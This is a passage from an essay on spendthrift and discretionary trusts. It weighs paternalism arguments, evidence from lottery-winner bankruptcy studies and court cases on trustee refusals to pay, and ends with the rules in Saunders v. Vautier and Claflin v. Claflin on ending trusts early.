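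Hirsch's second reply is that Gray was condemning parents for looking after their children. Judges of Gray's time thought such trusts came from "the best feelings of our nature". Philosophers who defend parental paternalism usually appeal to the child's helplessness, the parent's detailed knowledge of the child, and our confidence that the parent means well. But these grounds weaken with time. A woman of 35 is not helpless, her mother learns nothing more about her after dying, and the bank that runs the trust may never have met her. Hirsch accepts part of this objection. He thinks a restraint that gives a young heir time to mature can be desirable, but that a lifelong one comes close to "willful infantilization".

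His third reply is that the clause is not always paternalistic, because many beneficiaries welcome it and some ask for it. People who know that they overspend may want outside discipline, and some lock their savings accounts for that reason. If Ana wants the restraint, Dworkin's second condition is not met and her autonomy is intact. Hirsch also answers critics who supposed that a spendthrift trust must humiliate its beneficiary. He points out that few Americans feel humiliated by Social Security, the state pension scheme that forces nearly all of them to save, but he adds that the comparison may be unfair because Social Security covers everyone and a trust singles people out.

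This reply is sound but easy to overstate. A spendthrift clause also keeps creditors away, so a beneficiary may be grateful for that but indifferent or hostile to the ban on selling their interest. Ana may welcome the clause at 25 and want to be rid of it at 40. The fact that she once welcomed it is some evidence that it is good for her, but she did not promise anything, and the clause stays in force whether or not she still agrees.

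### Effects on character and work

Evidence could in principle test the claim that protection damages a person's character. Gray thought spendthrift trusts had an "irritating and demoralizing" effect and seldom produced valuable citizens. Writing about paternalism in general, Feinberg warned that adults treated as children will in time come to resemble them. This is plausible because people learn to handle money partly by making mistakes with it, and psychologists have found that people sometimes develop the character that others expect of them.

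Other researchers have found the opposite reaction, in which people work to disprove a low opinion of themselves. People may also learn habits from a restraint. Hirsch cites studies in which workers covered by compulsory pension plans saved more in total, and perhaps more of the money they controlled.

Gray's supporters also charged that the trusts encourage idleness. Any inheritance might do that, but the effect depends on the form of the trust. Ana receives $40,000 under a spendthrift trust whether she earns nothing or $200,000, so taking a job does not reduce that amount. Because she cannot draw on the capital, she may even have more reason to work for what she wants now. Discretionary and support trusts that pay more to a needier beneficiary control her spending better, but they carry a greater risk of discouraging work because they give her a reason to stay needy.

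Lottery winners provide some indirect evidence on work, because many of them also receive unearned income over a long period. In the studies that Hirsch reviews, few winners left the labour force, although an early study with a small sample found little commitment to work. The comparison with heirs is rough, because a lottery prize does not reflect a parent's opinion of the winner.

There is almost no evidence about trust beneficiaries themselves. Professor Bogert, whose treatise on trusts Hirsch quotes, conceded that "there are no statistics". His impression from reading many cases was that the beneficiaries were often weak characters, but he could not tell whether the trusts had made them so. Settlors have more reason to restrain heirs who are already in difficulty, and heirs who live quietly on their income do not appear in law reports. Gray's prediction about character may be right for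 some beneficiaries, but nobody has shown that it holds for most.

### Whether people waste windfalls

If most heirs would waste an outright gift, the case for restraining them would be much stronger. The legal scholar Thomas Jackson argued in 1985 that people systematically overspend and overborrow, and used this to defend the rule that people cannot waive their right to escape debts through bankruptcy. The same premise would support a spendthrift clause in every trust. Hirsch re-examined the psychological research and found evidence both for and against the premise.

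Jackson relied in part on anchoring, the tendency to fix on one figure and adjust too little for others. Suppose any one of five independent misfortunes would make a borrower default, and each has a 10% chance of happening. The chance that at least one happens is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%, so a borrower who fixes on the 10% will badly underestimate the danger. But Hirsch points out that a default may require several misfortunes together, such as losing a job and then failing to find another. If each has an independent 10% chance, the chance of both is 1%, and a borrower who fixes on the 10% will be too cautious.

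Other tendencies also have opposite effects. Some people neglect their distant future, but others enjoy looking forward to spending or dread debt enough to repay cheap loans early. People tend to think that accidents happen to others, yet most investors demand extra return for taking risks. A few people shop compulsively, and a few hoard.

The economist Milton Friedman's theory of consumption predicts that people will save a windfall, such as an inheritance, and spend only what it earns. At a 4% return, someone who inherits $500,000 would spend about $20,000 more a year, roughly what a trustee would have paid out. Psychologists have instead found that people sort money into separate mental accounts, often spending small windfalls freely and treating large lump sums as capital. People may also be more willing to spend inherited cash than inherited shares or land. If so, a spendthrift clause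 makes the most difference to small gifts, where the cost of running a trust may exceed the benefit, and to large gifts of cash.

Grief may also matter. A bereaved heir can be vulnerable to exploitation and prone to impulsive shopping, but low mood also makes people more averse to risk. Hirsch concludes that rapid waste of inheritances is a real danger, but that nothing about how people treat inherited money is "systematic".

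The best-known test of what people do with windfalls is *The Ticket to Easy Street?* (Hankins, Hoekstra and Skiba, 2011), which matched winners of a Florida state lottery game to bankruptcy records. According to Joshua Kennon's *Lottery Winners Go Bankrupt Just as Often as Non-Lottery Winners*, the researchers identified about 35,000 people who won between $600 and $150,000 from April 1993 to November 2002, and searched for bankruptcy filings in the five years before and after each win. They compared winners of $50,000 to $150,000 with winners of less than $10,000. Since chance decided how much a player won, any later difference between the groups should come from the money.

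Large lottery prizes postponed bankruptcy without preventing it, according to *Are people who win the lottery more likely to go bankrupt*. Winners of large prizes were less likely than winners of smaller ones to file in the first two years, but more likely to file in years three to five by a similar amount, so the two groups had about the same bankruptcy rate over the whole five years. Of all the winners, 1,943 (5.5%) went bankrupt within five years.

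This result is discouraging, because $100,000 should be enough to make a lasting difference to someone with heavy debts. In a 2008 draft, Hankins and colleagues suggested that extra money might fail because recipients care little about the future, keep the prize in a separate mental account, or get used to a more expensive life. A spendthrift clause would stop an impatient winner from spending 20 years' money at once. It would do less for someone whose spending habits had grown to match the yearly payment, because they would face the same adjustment when the trust ended.

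The study is also weak evidence that most people squander windfalls, since about 94% of the winners did not go bankrupt within five years. Bankruptcy is "arguably the most extreme signal of financial distress", as Skiba told Vanderbilt University's *Lotteries from big bucks to bankruptcy* (2009), so the records miss people who wasted a prize without going bankrupt. They also include people who went bankrupt because of illness or redundancy. Marginal Revolution's *Lottery Winners Do Not Avoid Bankruptcy* (2011) praises the lottery as a randomising device but notes that everyone in the sample plays the lottery. That limit may not be very serious, because more than half of American adults had played in the year before a 2005 survey. But the largest prize was well below what many trusts hold.

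Larger sums might have different effects. The researchers left out the 153 players who had won more than $150,000, and *Are people who win the lottery more likely to go bankrupt* cites no study of bankruptcy after bigger payouts, perhaps because so few people win them. An heir who receives $1,000,000 can clear debts that $100,000 would only reduce, but she can also adopt a much more expensive lifestyle.

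Heirs' behavior varied in the older studies of inheritances that Hirsch cites. Those who spent their inheritance did not necessarily waste it, since the money may have paid for time with small children or for a few easier years. Broader surveys found that thrifty people tended to be better educated and better off, though perhaps only because the wealthy find it easier to save. If heirs follow the same pattern, typical trust beneficiaries are not the ones most likely to spend the capital, because they mostly come from affluent families.

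None of these studies tests a spendthrift trust. A direct test would compare similar people who received similar sums with and without a spendthrift clause. Hirsch wrote in 1995 that the behaviour of trust beneficiaries had "never been tested empirically". A simple comparison would mislead because settlors do not assign clauses at random. If worried parents add the clause more often, restrained heirs will look worse off than unrestrained ones even if the clause helps them. States that changed their default rule might offer a cleaner comparison, because many trusts there would have gained or lost the restraint without the settlor thinking about it.

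### How settlors misjudge their heirs

Since heirs differ so much, much depends on whether settlors restrain the right ones. Parents usually know their children well and wish them well, and the law mostly leaves the decision to them. Hirsch nevertheless doubts that their judgement is reliable, for several reasons.

Affection may lead a parent to overrate a child and leave out a clause the child needs. Pride has the opposite effect, because people tend to rate others as less capable than themselves. Estate planners have often noticed this in clients who made their own fortunes. A parent who was once reckless with money may also assume that the children are reckless. Hirsch sees a real possibility that settlors underrate their heirs and are too eager to restrain them, though he does not claim that these errors add up to a consistent bias.

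Hirsch gives more weight to what he calls the "static attribution error", in which a settlor treats the heir as someone who will never change. A father may judge his son accurately when he signs his will, with the son 19 and crashing cars, but the will's restrictions may not take effect until the son is 45 and running an accounts department. Hirsch suggests that parents make this error partly because they are used to seeing their children as dependent and partly because they are reluctant to imagine a world in which they are dead.

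Even a settlor with perfect judgement cannot foresee what an heir will need. While Ana's mother is alive, she can respond to events by giving Ana money for a course one year and refusing to pay for a boat the next. She can also agree to end or change a spendthrift trust she set up. After her death, the terms stay as she left them. The restraint limits Ana most when she needs a large sum at once. An income of $40,000 will not cover $150,000 for an operation or a share in a business, and she cannot easily borrow against payments that no lender can seize. Hirsch therefore wants courts to have the power to lift unsuitable restraints.

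### When restraining everyone does more harm than good

A spendthrift clause is overbroad if it restrains heirs who do not need restraint. Whether it still benefits heirs on average depends on how much it harms a prudent heir, how much it helps a careless one, and how many there are of each.

Suppose each heir receives a gift worth $500,000. The clause costs a prudent heir 5% of that, or $25,000, in lost opportunities. It saves a careless heir 60%, or $300,000, that he would otherwise have wasted. These figures are illustrative. If a share *q* of heirs is careless, the clause produces a net gain when 0.60 × *q* exceeds 0.05 × (1 − *q*), or when *q* exceeds 0.05 ÷ 0.65, about 7.7%.

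Among 100 heirs of whom 10 are careless, the clause saves $3,000,000 and costs the other 90 heirs $2,250,000, a net gain of $750,000. If only 5 are careless, it saves $1,500,000 and costs $2,375,000, a net loss of $875,000. The threshold moves a good deal with the assumptions:

| Cost to a prudent heir | Saving for a careless heir | Share of careless heirs needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60% | 7.7% |
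| 5% | 30% | 14.3% |
| 15% | 60% | 20.0% |
| 15% | 30% | 33.3% |

The Florida bankruptcy rate of 5.5% and the 7.7% measure different things, so comparing them does not show that the clause loses money. The bankruptcy rate includes some winners who were unlucky rather than careless, and it omits careless winners who never went bankrupt.

The size of the cost is just as uncertain. Hirsch points out that an heir with other savings can largely undo the restraint by spending more of her savings, so the cost to her may be close to zero. For an heir with little besides the trust, the cost could be far above 5%. The 60% saving is probably too high an estimate, since a careless heir may waste each payment as it arrives.

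The calculation also leaves out the wrong that troubled Shiffrin and Cornell. Dworkin notes that if a person's good includes making her own decisions, whether a restraint has left her better off is partly a moral question. Suppose every heir, careless or prudent, would pay 5% of the gift to avoid being overruled. The clause is then worth 55% to a careless heir and costs a prudent one 10%, and the break-even share doubles to about 15.4%. Someone who agrees with Kant that nobody may override an adult's rational choice for that adult's own good would reject the calculation altogether.

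A positive average effect has different implications for a law than for a single will. A statute that put the clause in every trust would protect Ben by restricting David, who could fairly ask why his brother's carelessness should limit him. Hirsch doubts that lawmakers could justify such a statute even by counting total gains, because affluent families are the least likely to need it. If a mother with one daughter, Ana, thinks there is a 10% chance that Ana will be careless, both the possible benefit and the possible harm of the clause fall on Ana, so it resembles insurance that Ana might have bought herself.

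A settlor who can tell careless heirs from prudent ones does better than one who restrains them all. Suppose that, among the 100 heirs, settlors restrain 7 of the 10 careless ones and 18 of the 90 prudent ones. The clauses save $2,100,000 and cost $450,000, a net gain of $1,650,000, which is more than twice the gain from restraining everyone. On these figures, even rather poor judgement of character beats a standard clause, which counts against adding one to every trust, as some lawyers do.

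But on Cornell's view, restraining only some heirs has a drawback that a uniform clause avoids. If David's mother restrains all her children, David loses $25,000, but he can attribute the restraint to the lawyer's standard form. If she restrains only Ben, David keeps his $25,000, but Ben learns that their mother trusted David and not him.

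## How far a trustee may refuse to pay

A settlor who cannot foresee how her children will turn out can leave decisions about payment to the trustee of a discretionary trust. The trustee can refuse to pay a child while he is reckless and pay him a few years later, which a spendthrift clause cannot do. But trustees also misjudge beneficiaries, and some barely look into their circumstances. How well the trust protects a beneficiary therefore depends partly on which refusals a court will overturn.

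Suppose Ana's mother had instead let the bank pay Ana as much of the fund as it thought advisable "for her comfortable support". Ana asks for $15,000 for an operation, the bank refuses, and Ana sues.

### What the court asks

The judge starts with the terms of the trust, because they determine what the money is for. Justice Dreben explained in *Marsman v. Nasca* (1991) that in Massachusetts "comfortable support" means the standard of living the beneficiary was used to before the trust began. The same words can therefore justify larger payments to one person than to another.

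The trust's terms may also show whether the bank should count Ana's savings. If they don't, most American courts expect a trustee to consider a beneficiary's other means, according to Justice Shenk's opinion in the California case *Estate of Ferrall* (1953). Maher (2025), in *Trustee Distribution Discretion*, describes an Illinois trust whose terms required the trustee to do so. The court upheld the trustee's refusal to pay for nursing-home care because the beneficiary had over $1,000,000 elsewhere.

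The judge then asks whether the bank really made a decision. Studer (2016), writing about English law, explains that trustees must give thought to using a power, and that they fail to if they merely follow the settlor's instructions or don't realise the choice is theirs. Trustees also need facts. Under the *Restatement of Trusts*, a summary of American case law that judges often follow but don't have to, a trustee should be "reasonably informed" when acting (quoted in Flubacher, *Don't Tread on Me*).

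The bank's reasons for refusing must be honest and must relate to what Ana's mother wanted the trust to do. It may refuse because Ana's insurance will pay for the operation or because a doctor has advised against it, but not because its trust officer dislikes her or because a larger fund earns the bank higher fees.

If the refusal passes these tests and falls within the range of reasonable decisions, the judge upholds it, even if she would have approved the $15,000. If the bank has abused its discretion, she can order it to decide again or, in a clear case, to pay.

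### What "absolute" discretion changes

Many trusts give the trustee "sole", "absolute" or "uncontrolled" discretion. The bank still could not refuse Ana for whatever reason it liked, or for none, as those words taken literally would allow. Section 814 of the *Uniform Trust Code*, which the Massachusetts General Court enacted in *Discretionary powers; tax savings*, requires the trustee to act in good faith, follow the terms and purposes of the trust, and respect the beneficiaries' interests, however broad the wording. A trustee who answered to nobody would in effect own the money, and the comments on section 50 of the third edition of the *Restatement*, as summarised in *Common Errors in Federal Estate Tax Planning*, call such a trustee "a contradiction in terms".

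The words do narrow the review, however. How much they narrow it depends on which edition of the *Restatement* a state follows:

| Trustee's discretion | Second edition (1959) | Third edition |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, with a standard such as "support" | Must be reasonable | Must be reasonable |
| Ordinary, with no standard | Must be honest and free of improper motive | Must be reasonable |
| "Absolute" | Must be honest and free of improper motive | Must be honest and in the state of mind the settlor contemplated |

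Under either edition, a trustee who never exercises any judgement has abused the discretion.

Some states have set by statute how far courts may review a trustee's refusal to pay, and their rules differ. In 2008, Delaware's legislature told judges to use the second edition of the Restatement of Trusts, not the third, and that instruction remains in FindLaw's version of the statute, current to January 2026. The South Dakota Legislature's *Discretionary interests* (2007) lets a court review a refusal only if the trustee acts dishonestly, has an improper motive, or fails to act despite a duty to do so. It expressly forbids judges to ask whether the refusal was reasonable. The Maryland Code's *Discretionary powers subject to judicial control; abuse of discretion* (2015), by contrast, requires even a trustee with "absolute" discretion to stay within "the bounds of reasonable judgment". The Colorado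 Revised Statutes' *Discretionary powers* fall in between. They protect a trustee who honestly follows the trust's purposes and considers the beneficiaries' interests, and they forbid a judge to find abuse merely because the judge would have chosen differently.

A trustee with absolute discretion and no standard might sincerely believe that hardship builds character, and so refuse to pay for an operation that Ana cannot otherwise afford. A Maryland judge could overturn the refusal as unreasonable, but a South Dakota judge could do so only if Ana proved dishonesty or an improper motive. In Colorado, she could argue that the trustee had never considered her interests. Few trustees would refuse for such a reason, and courts in the three states would probably reach the same result in most disputes.

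Delaware and New Hampshire also describe a discretionary beneficiary's interest as "a mere expectancy", which helps to protect it from creditors. Both states still let a court review the trustee's conduct, so the beneficiary has some remedy. Halbach (1999), in *Significant Trends in Trust Law*, called it "overly simplistic" to suppose that such beneficiaries have no enforceable rights. He led the drafting of the third edition, so he was defending his own position. But he had a point, because if Ana can sue over an abuse, she has a right of some kind.

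### *Marsman v. Nasca*

Sara Marsman, a wealthy woman who lived near Boston, died in 1971. Her husband, known as Cappy, taught riding at a school and had relied on her money to live well. She left a third of the residue of her estate in trust for him. The trustees had to pay him the income, and they could also pay him principal for his "comfortable support and maintenance", in their "sole and uncontrolled discretion". Whatever was left at his death would go into a trust for Sally (Sara's daughter from her first marriage) and Sally's family. James Farr, the lawyer who had drafted the will, soon became the only trustee.

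Cappy lost his job in 1972 because of his age. In 1973 his whole income was $3,441, including $2,116 from a trust that had started with about $65,600. In February 1974 he told Farr that business was at a standstill and that he really needed some funds. Farr sent him $300 and wrote in the same letter that the will was "broad enough to permit a distribution of principal", but he asked Cappy to explain in writing why he needed support. He also suggested that whenever Cappy received principal, Sally should receive twice as much, though Sara had directed that Cappy's fund be kept separate.

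Cappy never asked again. By autumn his cheques were bouncing. In November he gave his house to Sally and her husband, Richard Marlette, keeping the right to live there until he died. In return they took over the mortgage payments, taxes, insurance and major repairs. Farr drew up the deed, so he knew that Cappy was giving up ownership in order to keep living there. He never told Cappy that the trust could pay those bills, and he did not ask about Cappy's finances until Cappy entered a nursing home in 1983.

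Cappy died in 1987. Marlette, by then a widower, had Farr send Cappy's second wife, Margaret, a notice to leave the house, and she sued. The trial judge held that Farr should have inquired into Cappy's needs and that, if he had, Cappy would have kept the house. The judge ordered Marlette to hand the house over to Margaret and ordered Farr to repay the Marlettes' expenses out of Cappy's trust, and out of his own pocket if the trust ran short.

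On appeal Farr argued that principal was only for extraordinary circumstances and that Sara had wanted him to be wary of requests. Dreben found nothing in the will to support this. A trustee cannot decide what a person needs for comfortable support without finding out how that person lives, so Farr had a duty to inquire even though his discretion was "uncontrolled".

But the appeal court changed the remedy. The Marlettes had given value for the house by maintaining it for years and had not known of any breach of trust, so Marlette kept it. More than $80,000 remained in Cappy's trust. The court ordered the trial judge to work out how much Farr should have paid to let Cappy keep the house, and to have it paid to Cappy's estate before Sally's family received the rest. Cappy's will left most of his property to Margaret, so she stood to gain some money but not her home.

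Farr paid nothing, because the will he had drafted excused a trustee from liability except for "willful neglect or default", and Dreben held that his conduct did not amount to that. Nobody had shown that he took advantage of Sara when he included the clause. He had neglected his duty for about twelve years, and the trust that Sara had set up for her daughter's family bore the cost.

### Mark and the unspent trust

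Mark, a severely autistic New Yorker who did not speak, could not ask for money as Cappy could. He was sixteen and living at a residential school when his mother, Marie, died in 2005, leaving a trust for his "care, comfort, support and maintenance". The trustees, Marie's lawyer and a large bank, had absolute discretion.

The lawyer later applied to become Mark's guardian, and the case came before a New York judge, Kristin Booth Glen. As Glen recounts in *Matter of JP Morgan Chase Bank N.A. (Marie H.)* (2012), the lawyer admitted at the hearing that he had not seen Mark since Mark was six and had spent no money on him. He had not even told Mark's school that the trust existed. The bank's excuse was that it had no institutional capacity to find out what Mark needed.

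Glen told the trustees to hire someone who could. Even so, by March 2010 they had spent only $3,525 for Mark's benefit, all of it on the care manager they had hired. The trust then held about $2.7 million, and the trustees had paid themselves about $52,500 in commissions.

The care manager first visited in December 2008. A staff member told her that, as far as she knew, Mark had had no visitors in five years. His epilepsy drug made him aggressive, and Medicaid, the public insurance that paid for his care, did not cover a version with fewer side effects. Over the next few years the care manager bought him communication devices, a trampoline and an exercise bike, and paid for meals out. By 2012 he was choosing his own meals, doing his laundry and showering with a staff member nearby. One day he waved goodbye and said "buh" as the care manager was leaving his classroom. He had also grown older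 and moved to a smaller home, so the spending may not account for all of his progress, but Glen had good reason to think it had helped.

She held that the trustees "abused their discretion by failing to exercise it". She wrote that they should lose some or all of their commissions for the years of inaction, and ordered them to account for Marie's estate as well. She refused to enforce a term excusing them from reporting until the trust ended, because Mark could not protect his own interests and nobody else was doing so.

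### *Walters v. Walters*

In the Canadian case of *Walters v. Walters*, the trustees had reasons for refusing to pay, and the court had to decide which were good. Ollie Walters left a trust for her husband, Gerald, and named their children as trustees, with absolute discretion to pay him capital. Hull & Hull's *When May a Court Interfere with a Trustee's Absolute Discretion* (2022) quotes her statement that his "comfort and welfare are my first consideration". Gerald asked for his living expenses, but the children refused, arguing that her statement was a wish rather than an order.

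A judge ordered Gerald's children, who were trustees, to pay him, finding that distrust and dislike of their father had influenced their refusal and that both were irrelevant. According to Tan (2022), in *Refusal to exercise discretion in discretionary trust due to extraneous matters actionable*, Ontario's Court of Appeal agreed that the dislike was irrelevant because it had nothing to do with Gerald's comfort. But the court found that the children had shown legitimate grounds for distrust, so they were entitled to investigate his circumstances before paying. It upheld the order but reduced the arrears, counting them from October 2019, when Gerald provided evidence about his banking.

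The distinction between distrust and dislike makes sense, because a father who misstates his finances may not need the money, while an unpleasant one may need it badly. It is harder to apply when trustees both distrust and dislike him. In Gerald's case, the children did not cross-examine him on the banking evidence, which made it harder to keep citing distrust as their reason for refusing to pay.

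### Telling protection from neglect

A trust's accounts don't show whether a trustee is protecting a beneficiary or neglecting him, because the trustee may pay nothing in either case. The New York lawyers Wilcenski and Pleat (2020), in *Administration of Special Needs Trusts*, suggest that a care manager could have found Mark, the beneficiary, thriving and in need of nothing. The trustees could then rightly have spent nothing. They had invested the fund and filed its tax returns, but their failure was that they knew nothing about Mark, so they could have had no reason relating to him for withholding money.

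A trustee can also be neglectful by paying too readily. Wilcenski and Pleat describe another trust for a disabled child, which shrank from just over $420,000 to about $3,200 in six years. The trustee, a bank, approved every discretionary payment the child's mother requested, including more than $50,000 for taxi rides that she said eased his stress. A court held that the bank should have investigated further.

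A protective refusal therefore depends on facts about the beneficiary, such as the harm a payment would do or a later need that the money must cover. Saving for the future is often a good reason to refuse. The Special Needs Alliance's *A Wake up Call for Professional Trustees and Parents* points out that a healthy child may one day want to go to university or buy a home. But trustees can also use saving as an excuse. In an earlier Massachusetts case that Dreben cites, a trustee sent beneficiaries a questionnaire, did not follow up incomplete answers, and defended its small payments as saving for illness in old age. The court did not accept that as grounds for "a persistent policy of niggardliness".

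Some refusals are neither protective nor neglectful. In *Estate of Ferrall*, a father left a trust for his daughter Faye Hamilton, who had multiple sclerosis. Her care cost $400 a month, and she had about $79 a month to pay for it. The trustees could draw on the $27,000 principal to meet her needs. When her husband, who was also her guardian, demanded payment, the trustees asked for his financial records within eleven days and investigated for themselves. They then refused because he was already paying her bills and had a legal duty to support her.

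The California Supreme Court upheld the refusal. Faye's father had plainly wanted to keep his money from her husband, since he had arranged for her to receive the whole fund if her husband died or the couple divorced. Paying the shortfall would also have used up the principal within about seven years. The refusal was well informed and followed the settlor's wishes, but it mainly protected the relatives who would inherit what was left.

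### Three requests

Clara, who is addicted to gambling, asks her trustee for $10,000 in cash. If the trustee has evidence that she will lose it at a casino, it can protect her by refusing and paying her landlord and a clinic directly. But it neglects her if it stops paying and stops calling, because her addiction may prevent her from asking for what she needs. It must also review its refusal later. If she recovers, it no longer has that reason to withhold cash, and lingering disgust at her gambling would be no better a reason than the Walters children's dislike of their father.

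If a beneficiary asks for help with living expenses but will not reveal his income, the trustee can usually insist on seeing it. Maher reports that an Illinois court upheld a refusal to pay someone who would not make financial disclosures, and that a Nevada court let a trustee ask for them even though the trust did not mention other resources. But the trustee has to make a real attempt to find out. Maher also describes a New York case in which a trustee repeatedly refused to pay educational expenses without trying to learn the beneficiary's finances, and the court found "reckless indifference". Farr did ask Cappy for an explanation, but he took Cappy's silence as the end of the matter, even when Cappy gave up his house. A beneficiary may fail to answer because he is hiding money, or because he is ashamed, ill or bad at paperwork, and the trustee has to consider which.

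Ben wants $80,000 to open a restaurant, though he has never worked in one. If the trust allows payments only for his support, the trustee can refuse without judging the plan, because opening a restaurant is not support. If the trust allows any payment for his benefit, the trustee should read the plan and may then refuse because it expects the restaurant to fail. A court would almost certainly uphold that decision, even in Maryland.

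The same deference would often protect a trustee who was too cautious to let David buy into a sound medical practice. Courts ask whether a refusal serves the settlor's purposes, whereas a soft paternalist would ask whether David is a well-informed adult who should be free to take the risk.

### Whether beneficiaries have enough of a remedy

Critics can fairly object that deferential review gives beneficiaries little practical help. Ana may have to prove that the bank acted dishonestly or never considered her request, while the bank holds most of the evidence. In *Estate of Ferrall* the court presumed that the trustees had acted in good faith. In Delaware a trustee generally doesn't have to show a beneficiary the letter of wishes, in which the settlor explains how she hopes the trustee will use its discretion. Cappy never learned that the trust could pay for his house, and Margaret found out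 from another lawyer only after his death. Mark's case came to light because his trustee happened to apply for guardianship.

The usual reply is that closer review would replace the trustee's choice with the judge's. Ana's mother chose the bank to make these decisions, not a judge who has never met the family. Peter Watts, a law professor, makes a version of this argument in *Trustees with Absolute Discretions*, where he criticises New Zealand judges for reviewing absolute discretions in the same way as ordinary ones, including by asking whether the trustees overlooked a relevant consideration. Grant (2022), in *The test for challenging a trustee's decision*, calls that question "a licence to unsettle trustee decisions", because a lawyer can often find some factor that the trustees missed. Uncertainty also harms beneficiaries. Wilcenski and Pleat report that many financial institutions now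 decline trusts for disabled people, largely because they cannot tell how a court will later judge them.

This reply is strong against judges who would set payments themselves, but weaker against judges who check that a trustee has looked into a beneficiary's needs. Glen made the trustees hire someone who could find out what Mark would enjoy, rather than choosing his trampoline herself. This distinction is harder to maintain when the trustee's failure is discovered too late. Because Cappy had died, the trial judge had to estimate what an informed trustee would have paid, which comes close to making the trustee's decision. A trustee can avoid this by inquiring in time.

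Other remedies do not require a judge to set payments. Under the *Uniform Trust Code*, trustees must report at least once a year and answer reasonable requests for information. A court may also remove a trustee who shows "a pattern of indifference", according to the comments in the Kansas Judicial Council's edition. Halbach notes that the *Restatement*'s third edition also entitles discretionary beneficiaries to relevant information about the basis for a trustee's decisions. In *Trusting Trust*, Gordon argues that trustees should explain their decisions much as judges do, partly because explanations build trust within families.

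Reasons would help Ana, who could read them and take them to a lawyer, but they would not have helped Mark. For someone in his position, the Special Needs Alliance suggests that the settlor name a person or committee to review the trustees' conduct and step in if the trustees do nothing.

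## When beneficiaries can end the protection

If Ana wins a lawsuit over a refused payment, she gets the payment but the trust continues. In England and much of the Commonwealth, beneficiaries can often end the trust itself, even if the settlor wanted it to last. American courts usually don't allow this while the trust still serves a purpose that mattered to the settlor.

Suppose Emil, who is 22, is the only beneficiary of a $500,000 fund. His father's will leaves it "to Emil, payable when he is 30", with the income added to the fund until then. Emil wants the money now, although the fund will be worth about $684,000 when he turns 30 if it earns 4% a year.

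### The rule in *Saunders v. Vautier*

The English rule is named after *Saunders v Vautier* (1841), although the British Columbia Law Institute reports that it dates to at least 1727. As Wilde (2023) recounts in *The nature of Saunders v Vautier applications*, a will left East India Company stock in trust for a child. The trustees were to accumulate the income until he was 25 and then give him everything. At 21, then the age of majority, he asked for the whole fund. Lord Langdale held that a beneficiary with "an absolute indefeasible interest" did not have to wait once he was old enough to give a valid receipt.

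At a later hearing, the parties disputed whether the stock was his yet. If he had to reach 25 to get anything, other people stood to inherit if he died before then, and he could not ignore their interest. Lord Cottenham held that the stock already belonged to him and that the will only delayed delivery. Lawyers call an interest like his *vested* and one that depends on an uncertain event, such as reaching 25, *contingent*.

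Small differences in wording can therefore decide whether a beneficiary has to wait. The Alberta Law Reform Institute's *The Rule in Saunders v. Vautier*, a paper commissioned in 1969, compares two gifts. "To A $20,000 payable at 25" gives A an immediate right to the money and postpones only the payment, so A can normally claim it on reaching majority. "To A at 25 $20,000" normally gives A nothing before 25. A parent might use either phrase to mean the same thing.

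Judges later extended the rule to groups of beneficiaries, who can end a trust if they are all adults of sound mind, together own the whole benefit, and all consent. If a fund goes to A at 26, or to B if A dies younger, A and B can claim it together as soon as both are adults. A settlor cannot exclude the rule by forbidding beneficiaries to use it, but he can make it hard to use by giving an interest to people who cannot consent, such as A's future children.

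The usual justification for letting beneficiaries end a trust early is that the fund belongs to them, so the settlor no longer controls it. This has the same weakness as Lord Eldon's reasoning about life incomes, because it assumes that someone who owns a fund payable at 30 has a right to it at 22. Wilde quotes Lord Herschell, who in 1895 thought it "needless to inquire" whether courts could have respected settlors' wishes, since the rule was too well settled to question.

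Langdale had suggested a more practical reason in 1842. A beneficiary with a vested interest could sell it or borrow against it anyway, so making him wait would force him to raise the money on worse terms. A buyer who wants a 5% return would pay Emil about $463,000 for the right to $684,000 in eight years, $37,000 less than the fund is worth today. A buyer who wants 8% would pay about $370,000. If Emil is determined to get the money early, the delay doesn't protect it and gives part of it to the buyer.

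This reasoning depends on the beneficiary being free to sell, which English law guarantees by refusing to enforce a bare ban on sale. In a state that enforces spendthrift clauses, Emil's father could have prevented the sale too.

### *Claflin v. Claflin*

Wilbur Claflin left his son Adelbert a third of the proceeds from the remaining personal property in his estate. The trustees were to pay Adelbert $10,000 at 21, $10,000 at 25 and the balance at 30. Adelbert collected the first payment and, before he was 25, sued for the rest. In *Claflin v. Claflin* (1889), Justice Field of the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court agreed that Adelbert's interest was vested and that nobody else had any interest in the fund, but refused to give him the money early. English judges would have given it to him.

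Field relied on *Broadway National Bank v. Adams* and its argument that a settlor may restrict a gift because the property is his. Massachusetts judges had previously ended trusts early, but only when the trust had achieved its purpose or nobody could give a good reason for continuing it. In one earlier case, a beneficiary had come to own the whole fund because of a gap in the will that the testator apparently had not noticed. In Adelbert's case, Field wrote, nothing had happened that "the testator did not anticipate".

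Wilbur had not included a spendthrift clause, so Adelbert could sell his interest and his creditors could take it. Field saw no reason to ignore the restriction Wilbur had imposed merely because Wilbur had not imposed others. He also thought the delay had some use, because Adelbert was less likely to spend money while the trustees held it.

That is plausible for a young man who spends whatever is in his account but would not go looking for a buyer. It is less plausible for one set on getting the money. How much less depends on whether a buyer of Adelbert's interest could demand the fund immediately or would have to wait, as Adelbert did, and Field did not decide this. If the buyer could collect at once, Adelbert could have sold for nearly the full value and the delay would have achieved very little. Another court had already ordered trustees to hand over a bankrupt beneficiary's interest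 when he was 24, two years before he was due to receive it.

The U.S. Supreme Court followed the same approach in *Shelton v. King*. The Court reasoned that paying early would "substitute the will of the chancellor for that of the testator". It too noted that the will had provided for everything that had happened.

### What counts as a material purpose

American courts developed *Claflin* into a test. When all the beneficiaries agree, a court may end the trust only if continuing it is not necessary to achieve any "material purpose" of the settlor. Section 411 of the *Uniform Trust Code* adopts this test for cases where the settlor is dead or does not consent.

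The code gives little guidance on which purposes are material. According to the ACTEC Foundation's *Trust Modification*, the drafters' comments rely on the third edition of the *Restatement of Trusts*. Under that edition, as quoted by Greenleaf Trust, a wealth management firm, a settlor's purpose is to be inferred from the terms of the trust, the kinds of interest it creates and the surrounding circumstances. A will that delays payment until the beneficiary turns 30 is fairly good evidence that the settlor thought the beneficiary would be too young before then.

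Courts can find a protective purpose even in a trust without a spendthrift clause. In *319 Mass. 693* (1946), a testator had left Ruby May Allen an income for life, payable twice a year, with the principal kept for her children. Allen was free to sell her income, but the Massachusetts court still found that the testator had meant to protect her by having a trustee manage the fund. On that reasoning, almost any trust that pays income at intervals might have a material purpose.

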